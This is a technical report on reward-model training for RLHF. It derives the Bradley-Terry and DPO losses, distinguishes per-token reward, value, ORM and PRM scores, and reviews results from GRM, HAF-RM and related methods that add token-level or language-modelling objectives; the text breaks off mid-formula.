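# Training reward models with token-level and sequence-level objectives

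## What does a reward model learn from a preference between whole responses?

A reward model is a language model fitted with an output that scores text. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train another language model, because that training needs far more judgements than people could give. In the usual setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second model learns to write text that scores well. Most of the technical questions about reward models arise because people nearly always judge a response as a whole, while language models read and write it in small pieces called tokens.

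### From text to a score

A token is a word or part of a word. A response is the full text a model gives to a prompt, and it ends with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models, turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The part of the network that produces these vectors is called the backbone. In an ordinary language model, an output layer on top of the backbone converts each vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

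To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, removed that output layer and made the network produce a single number. The replacement, the score head, is tiny. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the formula as

$$r(x, y) = w^{\top} h_{\text{last}} + b,$$

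where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $h_{\text{last}}$ the vector at the last token. For a vector of 4,096 entries that makes 4,097 adjustable numbers, on top of a backbone with billions. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, describe the same layout as the typical one. The last token is the natural place to read the score because no earlier vector reflects the whole response. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that adding a special token to mark the end of the text sometimes helped.

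### How the score trains a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train to earn high rewards. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers don't let it chase the score alone, though. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts with the reward

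$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives a response 148 times the probability that the starting model did, the penalty is 0.1 × log 148, or about 0.5.

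The penalty discourages the policy from producing only one kind of output and keeps its text close to the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training a range of policies against one reward model and having labellers compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

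The reward model scores the summary once, at the end. The drift penalty can be applied at every token, as it was in InstructGPT. This gives even the simplest version of RLHF a per-token signal, but the signal measures distance from the starting model, not quality.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

How does a choice between two texts become a training signal for a number? The standard answer comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, derives the loss from it in a few lines. Suppose every item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

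$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 then beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so each pair of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ contributes

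$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Askell and colleagues write it as $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}})$, which is the same quantity.

If a reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1.0. The sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.731, so the model assigns a 73.1% probability to the labeller's choice. The loss is the negative natural log of that probability, 0.313. Had the labeller picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

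Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.0 and the loss at 0.313. The loss therefore doesn't determine the zero point, and both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues set it afterwards by shifting the scores until human-written texts averaged zero. Because the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, each prompt's scores could also be shifted by a different amount without changing the loss. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a response scoring 1.2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.9 on another.

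*Think, then Score* (2026) gives the derivatives of the loss for one pair, which are $-(1 - \sigma)$ for the chosen score and $+(1 - \sigma)$ for the rejected score, where $\sigma$ is the predicted probability of the human choice. Training therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength, which is 0.269 in the worked example. When the chosen score is 4 above the rejected score, the push is only 0.018. The push is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the rejected score rises further above the chosen score, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* isn't quite right to describe it as largest for pairs with similar scores.

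Those pushes act on the score head's output at only one position per response, the last token. If the two responses have 300 and 200 tokens, the head could produce 500 scores, but the loss uses only two. The gradient travels back through the backbone to earlier tokens, so the network learns from the entire text, but the loss doesn't train it to put sensible scores on earlier positions. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, on backbones of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At the last token, they picked the preferred response in 84% to 94% of pairs. Halfway through both responses, they picked it in 48% to 60%, where chance is 50%. Having less text to judge can't explain most of this gap, because a different training loss raised the halfway figure to 88.9% on the largest backbone.

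### What one verdict can teach

A preference label records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the model has to infer the reason from patterns across many pairs, so if winning responses tend to be detailed or polite, it may learn to reward detail and politeness even where they did not affect the choice.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of human judges preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Training on preferences between whole summaries had evidently made it sensitive to a few decisive words. But the model had also learned to favour longer summaries. When an improving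 edit made the summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans.

The verdicts are noisy too. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time. The model behind the loss is also a simplification. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it does not allow ties, assumes that preferences never form a cycle, and reduces all the qualities of a response to a single number.

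### Training a policy directly on preferences

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same comparisons can train a policy with no separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal above, a high score minus $\beta$ times the drift. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

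The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. It is one of those per-prompt shifts to which the Bradley-Terry loss is blind, and it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

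$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, measures how much more likely a text is under the trained model than under the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response is 148 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, and the rejected response is 1/148 as likely. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.5, their difference is 1.0, and the loss is again 0.313. The label still applies to whole responses, but the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so researchers have since derived token scores from the implicit reward.

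### Four meanings of a number on a token

When a reward model produces a number at every token, that number has four common interpretations. An example shows how they differ. A language model is asked what three lamps cost with delivery, if each lamp costs 4 dollars and delivery costs 5 dollars. It answers in three steps: "3 × 4 = 12", "12 + 5 = 18", "The total is 18". The correct total is 17.

The number may be a reward for that token alone. A designer might assign −1 to the wrong "18" in the second step and 0 to every token before it.

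The reward model may learn a value, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected sum of all rewards still to come from a given point. If the only reward arrives at the end, value is the expected final reward given the text so far. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the policy reaches it in 90 of 100 attempts that continue from the first step. The value there is 0.9. If the second step contains an error, the value after it might be 0.05, since the policy seldom goes back to correct itself. The drop of 0.85 is a reasonable measure of the harm the second step did, and Nikulkov uses such differences to work out what each token contributed to the final score.

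It may be the probability that the final answer is correct, which is what an outcome reward model (ORM) outputs. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their ORM by copying one label, correct or incorrect, onto every token of a solution. In the lamp example, every token gets the label 0, even those in the flawless first step. But other training solutions start the same way and reach the correct answer, so the best prediction after step one is the share of solutions with that opening that succeed. This seems much like a value, and Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, said it could be seen as one. Lambert distinguishes the two because an ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while a value function learns from the policy's current output and changes with it.

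The reward may instead apply to a single reasoning step, as it does in a process reward model (PRM). A PRM can rate the first step correct and the second incorrect, regardless of whether the final answer is correct.

| Meaning of the number | After "3 × 4 = 12" | After "12 + 5 = 18" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the token | 0 | −1 |
| Value | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a correct final answer (ORM) | label 0, best prediction near 0.9 | label 0, best prediction near 0.05 |
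| Verdict on the step (PRM) | right | wrong |

The ORM predictions in the table assume that the same policy wrote the training solutions.

Authors don't use these names consistently. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues put the ORM's label after each step, not on each token. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines an ORM as giving one score to the whole solution, while *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) defines it as predicting the chance that a completion leads to a correct answer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a verifier trained on final-answer labels a value model. In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025), the "process verifier" learns from value estimates based on eight sampled continuations of each partial solution. Askell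 and colleagues use "value head" for what this report calls a score head.

PRM labels vary as well. Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether all steps so far are correct, so "The total is 18", which comes after a mistake, counts as wrong. Lightman and colleagues supervised solutions only up to the first mistake, so the same line gets no label. The safest way to interpret a per-token score is by the label used to train it and that label's position, but even this can mislead. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels for final-answer correctness only 77% of the time. They suspect that checking the steps was easier to learn than working out the answer, and warn that this may be specific to maths.

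### Adding a token term to the loss

A sequence-level objective computes its loss from one score per response, as Bradley-Terry does. A token-level objective has a separate term for each token. Most ways of combining them fit one formula:

$$L = L_{\text{seq}} + \lambda L_{\text{tok}}, \qquad L_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, \ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at token $t$, the mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for those that don't, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the token term. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary reward model.

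The token-level term can be the standard loss for training language models to predict the next token, $\ell_t = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which needs no labels beyond the text itself. Askell and colleagues added this loss on the preferred response to their preference loss. Cobbe and colleagues added it at equal weight to a correctness loss that was already token-level by default. This loss trains the backbone but doesn't directly train the per-token scores.

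The token term may instead act on the scores themselves, pulling each one towards a target. Some targets add new information, such as the roughly 800,000 human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Other targets copy the whole-response verdict, as the ORM's repeated label does, or derive from it. For example, Nikulkov pulls every earlier score towards the model's own score at the last token, and blocks the gradient through that last score so that it isn't pulled towards the others. Copied targets require no extra labelling, but they don't identify which token was at fault. The model has to learn that from comparisons across many responses, as it does under Bradley-Terry.

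Weights from different papers are hard to compare because some papers sum over tokens, while the formula above averages. Nikulkov sums the squared gaps between the earlier scores and the last one. With a gap of 0.5 at each of 400 tokens, the summed term is 100 before any weighting, and the averaged term would be 0.25. The Bradley-Terry loss for the worked pair is 0.313.

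## Does an added language-modelling loss make whole-response scores more accurate?

Adding a language-modelling loss makes whole-response scores more accurate in most published tests. The average gain ranges from under one point of accuracy to about ten, and tends to be largest when preference data are scarce. The model keeps the word-prediction layer that developers normally remove when they build a reward model. This layer learns from text, while a score head on the same backbone learns from preferences. The reason this helps is less clear, because most versions use only the preference data that the score head already learns from.

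### How two losses train one backbone

Write $h_t$ for the backbone's vector at token $t$, $w$ for the score head's weights, and $p_t$ for the list of next-token probabilities that the word-prediction layer computes from $h_t$. That layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. With a Bradley-Terry loss on the scores and a next-token loss $\ell_{t+1}$ at each position, the gradients at the vectors are

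$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BT}}}{\partial h_{\text{last}}} = \mp(1 - \sigma)\, w, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} = W^{\top}(p_t - e_{t+1}).$$

The sign is minus for the chosen response and plus for the rejected one. The list $e_{t+1}$ has a 1 for the actual next token and 0s everywhere else.

Training moves each vector against its gradient. The preference loss therefore moves the last vector of the chosen response along $w$ and the last vector of the rejected response in the opposite direction. The text loss moves each vector towards the row of the actual next token and away from the rows of tokens to which the model gave too much probability. In a chosen response of 300 tokens, the preference loss applies at one position, while the text loss applies at all 300.

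Both gradients then pass back through the same layers, and each backbone weight changes according to their weighted sum. Where they have opposite signs, they partly cancel. Only the preference loss trains the score head's weights, so the text loss can change a score only by changing the backbone. It affects the vector that the score head reads only through the shared weights that compute it, because that vector is at the end-of-sequence token, which has no next token to predict.

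### A verifier for maths problems

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues compared verifiers trained only to predict whether a solution was correct with verifiers also trained on next-token prediction. They used the verifiers to pick one solution out of 100, and called the joint version "a strict improvement". They reasoned that a verifier with a better model of the language used in solutions should be better at telling those solutions apart.

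The score head in this experiment had only two parameters of its own, a gain and a bias, which rescaled the word-prediction layer's output for one special token that Cobbe and colleagues reserved for the verifier's predictions. Half of the training data was language data, made up of the dataset's original solutions, each repeated 100 times to match the 100 sampled solutions per problem. By default the verifier started from the generator, the model that wrote the candidate solutions. The generator had already trained on the original solutions for two epochs, so little of the language data was new to the verifier.

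The result comes from one family of models on grade-school maths, with labels for correctness rather than preference. Because the verifier was token-level by default, the experiment is also weak evidence about models that give a single score at the end.

### GRM

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to ordinary preference data in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They were concerned that the score head's weights $w$ start out random, so the preference gradient initially pushes the backbone in an arbitrary direction. Earlier work, mostly on image models, had found that this can distort what a network learned in pretraining and make it less accurate on unfamiliar data.

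One test for this distortion compared an ordinary reward model with one whose backbone was frozen, so that only the score head could learn. With 8,000 training pairs, the ordinary model was more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source (66.1% against 62.2%). It was less accurate on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (65.1% against 68.8%), and the two models were level on MT-Bench, also unfamiliar. With 40,000 pairs or more, the ordinary model was more accurate on all three. Distortion therefore seems to be mainly a problem with small datasets.

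Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) minimises

$$L = (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha L_{\text{reg}},$$

with $\alpha$ usually 0.01. They tried three versions of the second term. One is the DPO loss on the word-prediction layer, and another is DPO without the reference model, which saves memory. The third is a supervised loss on the chosen response,

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big).$$

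This loss is almost the same as the usual next-token loss scaled by $\beta$, although its formula looks different. If a response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, then $\log \pi$ is −300. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid's input is −30 and the loss is almost exactly 30, a tenth of the summed next-token loss. Multiplied by $\alpha = 0.01$, it adds 0.3 to the total, while the Bradley-Terry loss adds about 0.69 when the two scores are equal.

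The table gives accuracies for a backbone of 2 billion parameters trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons.

| Training method | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Average of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| With DPO, no reference model | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
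| With supervised loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| With next-token loss on pretraining text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |

With 400,000 pairs, the supervised version still led the ordinary model by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment, but by only 1.1 on familiar data and 2.2 on MT-Bench. The three versions were about equal with this much data. On RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, a 7-billion-parameter model with the supervised loss and a linear score head scored 78.3 after training on 40,000 pairs, against 68.2 for the ordinary model. After 400,000 pairs, the scores were 79.5 and 76.3.

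Some differences in these results are probably noise. Yang and colleagues tried the plain next-token loss with a weight of 0.001, which as written is nearly identical to their supervised loss. With 40,000 pairs, its results differed from those in the table by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The 8.4-point gain on HHH-Alignment is well outside that range, but several other gains are close to it. In one variant, with a linear score head and the reference-free DPO loss, the small model's RewardBench average fell from 64.5 to 61.7.

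The theory behind GRM starts with a reward model trained against an adversarial policy, which is optimized for high scores while staying close to the reference model. The adversary's objective is higher when the reward model gives high scores to many texts that the reference model might write, so reducing that objective discourages unwarranted high scores. Yang and colleagues rewrite the objective, under an assumption about the average reward, as a supervised loss on the chosen responses. But they then replace the adversary, whose probabilities follow entirely from the scores, with a separate word-prediction layer. Making the chosen text more likely then no longer limits any score directly, so the derivation is a reason to try the loss but doesn't explain why it works.

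### An outside test of GRM

Accuracy on fixed pairs matters less than how a reward model performs when a policy or search procedure optimises its scores. Yang and colleagues tested this with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n responses, the gold scores of GRM's picks kept rising as n grew to 405. Gold scores also rose throughout PPO training with GRM.

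Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, repeated these tests and found a smaller benefit. With the same small backbone, source of training data and gold model, GRM's gold score rose quickly and then declined under PPO. In best-of-n sampling it rose slowly and levelled off, while the ordinary reward model's score declined. They then trained the reward models on a different dataset, so that the test prompts were unfamiliar. This time GRM's gold score fell as n grew in best-of-n sampling but rose under PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, neither GRM nor the ordinary model clearly showed a decline in gold score.

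Zhang and colleagues say that scoring and text generation conflict in GRM, making training unstable and sensitive to the weight $\alpha$. Their account isn't neutral, because they were promoting a rival method. They also took their RewardBench figures for GRM from the original paper, so those figures aren't independent evidence of its accuracy gains.

### HAF-RM

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, chose DPO for the second loss and gave it a larger weight:

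$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{DPO}}.$$

Liu and colleagues published the work at ACL in July 2025. They compared three ways of training on the same pairs: the Bradley-Terry loss alone, DPO alone with its implicit reward as the score, and the two together. Two of their five datasets concern safety (Harmless and Beaver Safe), and three concern the quality of ordinary answers (Helpful, Chatbot Arena and Alpaca Human Pref). The backbones were Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B.

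| Backbone and method | Helpful | Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Beaver Safe | Alpaca | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, ordinary | 64.3 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.0 | 58.4 | 69.50 |
| Phi-2, DPO | 69.7 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 87.8 | 52.6 | 68.64 |
| Phi-2, HAF-RM | 76.4 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 74.12 |
| Mistral-base, ordinary | 72.6 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 50.4 | 67.06 |
| Mistral-base, DPO | 64.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 91.7 | 53.8 | 69.76 |
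| Mistral-base, HAF-RM | 73.0 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 | 71.82 |
| Mistral-Instruct, ordinary | 76.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 56.3 | 73.16 |
| Mistral-Instruct, DPO | 74.3 | 70.3 | 81.9 | 92.7 | 60.3 | 75.90 |
| Mistral-Instruct, HAF-RM | 75.8 | 73.1 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 63.1 | 76.52 |

HAF-RM has the best average on every backbone. It is best in nine of the 15 combinations of backbone and dataset and ties with DPO in one. On Beaver Safe, it loses to DPO on every backbone, by 3.8 to 6.3 points. It also loses narrowly to the ordinary reward model on Chatbot Arena with Phi-2 and on Helpful with Mistral-Instruct. On Mistral-Instruct, its average is only 0.62 points above DPO's, and that result comes from a single random seed.

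Another weakness of the comparison on the Mistral backbones is that Liu and colleagues trained HAF-RM with three times the learning rate of the ordinary model, so the added loss was not the only difference. The rates were equal for Phi-2, so its gain of 4.62 points is the least confounded of the three.

The HAF-RM paper also trained models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same kind. HAF-RM's average gain over the ordinary model was small: 1.57 points for Phi-2, 0.86 for Mistral-base and 2.26 for Mistral-Instruct. After training on Chatbot Arena, HAF-RM did worse than the ordinary model on all three backbones.

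The gains on RewardBench look larger but are uneven. For Mistral-Instruct the average gain is 7.80 points, but most of it comes from the model trained on Alpaca Human Pref, the smallest dataset, where HAF-RM led by 32.77 points. Without that result the average is about 1.6. For Phi-2 the average gain is 1.67 points. The paper prints 8.35 as the average, but that is the sum of the five differences.

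DPO alone did far worse than chance on unfamiliar data. After training on Helpful, it scored the right response higher in only 14% to 19% of the related RewardBench pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. It compares a score head with DPO's implicit reward in a simplified setting where both fit the training pairs perfectly. The score head can generalise through the hidden vectors, while the implicit reward fails on tokens absent from training. This is a good reason to take the score from a separate head, even if the DPO loss helps train the backbone.

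The HAF-RM scores were also better for choosing between responses. With Phi-2, HAF-RM picked GPT-4's top choice out of four responses 33.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary model and 25% for random choice. With Mistral-Instruct and eight responses, the figures were 18.2%, 16.0% and 12.5%.

### Where the gain comes from

Liu and colleagues describe their second loss as token-level supervision. But DPO compares only the totals for whole responses, which makes it a sequence-level objective. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability of each token in the chosen response is

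$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = -\beta(1 - \sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is the probability that DPO assigns to the recorded choice. The expression doesn't depend on $t$. A decisive word and a comma in the same response get the same push, and every token in the rejected response gets the same push the other way.

The second loss uses the same labels that train the score head. Liu and colleagues note that DPO and the Bradley-Terry loss share an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The second loss therefore adds no information about which responses people prefer or which words made the difference. If it helps, it must change how the backbone learns from the same labels.

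Liu and colleagues make two claims about how this happens. The first is that joint training calibrates a representation that both output layers share, and so gives a better model than the reward loss alone. Their proof doesn't establish this for the scores. Let $R$ be a model's error on rewards and $P$ its error on word prediction. The jointly trained model $J$ has the lowest possible value of $R + \alpha P$, so it does at least as well on this sum as the model $S$ trained on rewards alone:

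$$R(J) + \alpha P(J) \le R(S) + \alpha P(S).$$

But $S$ has the lowest possible reward error, so $R(S) \le R(J)$. Together the two inequalities give $P(J) \le P(S)$. The proof shows that joint training improves word prediction, but it relies on reward-only training being at least as good on rewards. Any gain in scoring accuracy must therefore come from something the proof leaves out, such as better generalisation from limited data or easier optimisation.

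Liu and colleagues also claim that the policy loss stops the backbone's internal representation from degrading. The supporting bound assumes a single ideal representation, and it favours joint training only if several unmeasured constants have the right sizes. They reasonably describe the argument as an intuitive explanation.

Their experiments give more support to the idea of easier optimisation. Even with a weight of 0.1 on the policy loss, training reached the same loss in a fraction of the time, probably because the word-prediction layer starts with useful weights and sends gradients back from every position, while the score head has to learn its direction first. The model also overfitted sooner, and Liu and colleagues had to stop training early. They trained each model for 3,200 steps of 16 pairs, only about one pass through Beaver Safe, their largest dataset, where HAF-RM beat the ordinary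 model by 7 to 8 points. Some of that lead may exist only because the ordinary model was undertrained. Training it for longer, at a learning rate tuned for it, would show how much.

Sharing a backbone may also introduce a bias. Liu and colleagues compared text from HAF-RM's word-prediction layer with text of similar quality from a DPO model. HAF-RM nearly always gave its own text a larger scoring advantage than an independent reward model did. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two output layers share preferences, but it also means the reward model may overrate text in its own style.

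### Does protecting the backbone help by itself?

In one test from the GRM experiments, Yang and colleagues applied the next-token loss to web pages, papers and books instead of the preference data. Accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 70.3% to 74.5% with 40,000 preference pairs, and from 73.4% to 79.2% with 400,000, the latter about as much as with the chosen responses. The substituted text contains no information about preferences between responses, so most of the benefit in the larger experiment can't come from extra exposure to the chosen responses. The ranking of the losses with 40,000 pairs is also consistent with this. DPO helped least, and it trains the model to move away from its starting point, whereas the supervised loss keeps plausible text probable.

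Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested a way to protect the backbone's representations without any text prediction. They kept a frozen copy of the starting backbone and penalised the squared distance between its vectors and the reward model's, averaged over the response tokens. Their large reward models learned from a smaller model's preference labels, a setup used to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. The table shows by how many percentage points an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset, HelpSteer3, exceeded the accuracy of its 1-billion-parameter teacher.

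| Training method | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on changes to the vectors | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

All three ways of limiting change in the backbone helped, including stopping training sooner. This is the best evidence that such limits can improve a reward model without adding any information. Each reduction of the penalty's weight, from 0.01 to 0.0001, improved the results. The method added about 14% to training time.

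The method didn't always work. With a different family of models, training on HelpSteer3 left the large model 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it acted on didn't fix this. Le and colleagues say their experiments don't show that drift in the vectors is the only cause of poor transfer. Large gaps between datasets remained even when they trained on the original labels.

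### Other ways to train the shared vectors

Some newer designs use a different second objective. *GRAM* (2025) trains a generative reward model, which expresses a preference by generating text, in two stages. The model first learns to produce varied responses to a prompt, then learns to compare them. Zhang and colleagues instead added a second scoring layer that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 40,000 preference pairs, their model scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 69.5 for the best version of GRM. But it also learned from 20,000 human-rated responses, which may account for part of its lead.

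Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, used only the ordinary preference labels but applied them to vectors in the middle of responses. For each training pair they picked two positions $i < j$ in the chosen response, another position $m$ in the chosen response, and a position $n$ in the rejected one. To the Bradley-Terry loss they added a contrastive term, which as a quantity to minimise is

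$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h^c_i, h^c_j)\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(\cos(h^c_m, h^r_n))\big).$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The first part pulls vectors within a good response together, and the second pushes them away from vectors in the bad one. For a single prompt, differences in topic or wording could be enough to satisfy this, but training over many prompts favours a backbone that encodes early in a response whether it is likely to turn out well.

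The method raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on two maths benchmarks whose training problems had supplied the preference data. AUROC is the probability that a random correct solution scores above a random incorrect one. The average gain on five unfamiliar maths benchmarks was 0.04. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. When Nath and colleagues used the scores in PPO, the share of problems solved was on average 1.7 percentage points higher than for policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

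The hidden vectors were informative by themselves. Nath and colleagues averaged the final vectors of the preferred training solutions and measured how similar each new solution was to that average. Discarding solutions with negative similarity before a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 55.6% to 59.6%. The scores also separated correct from incorrect solutions more reliably when the model had seen only part of the text. However, an unfinished response can get a high score because it seems likely to end well, which is a problem in tasks such as creative writing, where developers may want incomplete work to score low.

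## Can every token be trained to predict the verdict on the whole response?

An added loss can train the scores at earlier tokens to predict the final score, at least approximately. If the loss has a small weight, accuracy at the last token hardly changes. On half-finished responses, Nikulkov's ordinary reward models were right 48% to 60% of the time, while models trained with the added loss were right 58% to 89% of the time. It is less clear whether this training also improves whole-response scores.

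### What the ordinary loss leaves open

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that Bradley-Terry training on full responses allows any scores on partial responses, because it uses only the last-token scores. In the paper's extreme example, a reward model outputs zero at every token except the last and still reaches the lowest possible loss. Such a model would be useless for reward-guided generation, which uses scores for candidate next tokens to adjust a language model's probabilities as it writes.

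The theorem concerns what the loss allows, but training may still produce something better. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,000 responses to one prompt and scored each with an ordinary reward model after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Dropping every response whose score at token 256 was below that of the eventual highest scorer would have saved about 85% of the tokens. That threshold is known only in hindsight, but a practical version that repeatedly drops the lowest-scoring partial responses reached rewards on one GPU that best-of-n sampling needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match.

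This doesn't contradict the near-chance figures. Sun and colleagues compared responses from one model at the same position and checked the partial scores against the reward model's own final scores. Nikulkov compared scores at the midpoints of two responses, which can fall at different positions and on different kinds of token, and checked them against recorded preferences. The kind of token strongly affects the score in an ordinary reward model. With a Llama 3.1 8B backbone, the root-mean-square change in score from one token to the next was about 3 points. An ordinary model's early scores can therefore carry information, but its training doesn't guarantee that they will.

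### Copying the verdict to every token

The oldest remedy gives every token the label of the whole response. For a response of $T$ tokens with outcome label $y$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, Lambert writes the loss as

$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y \log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big],$$

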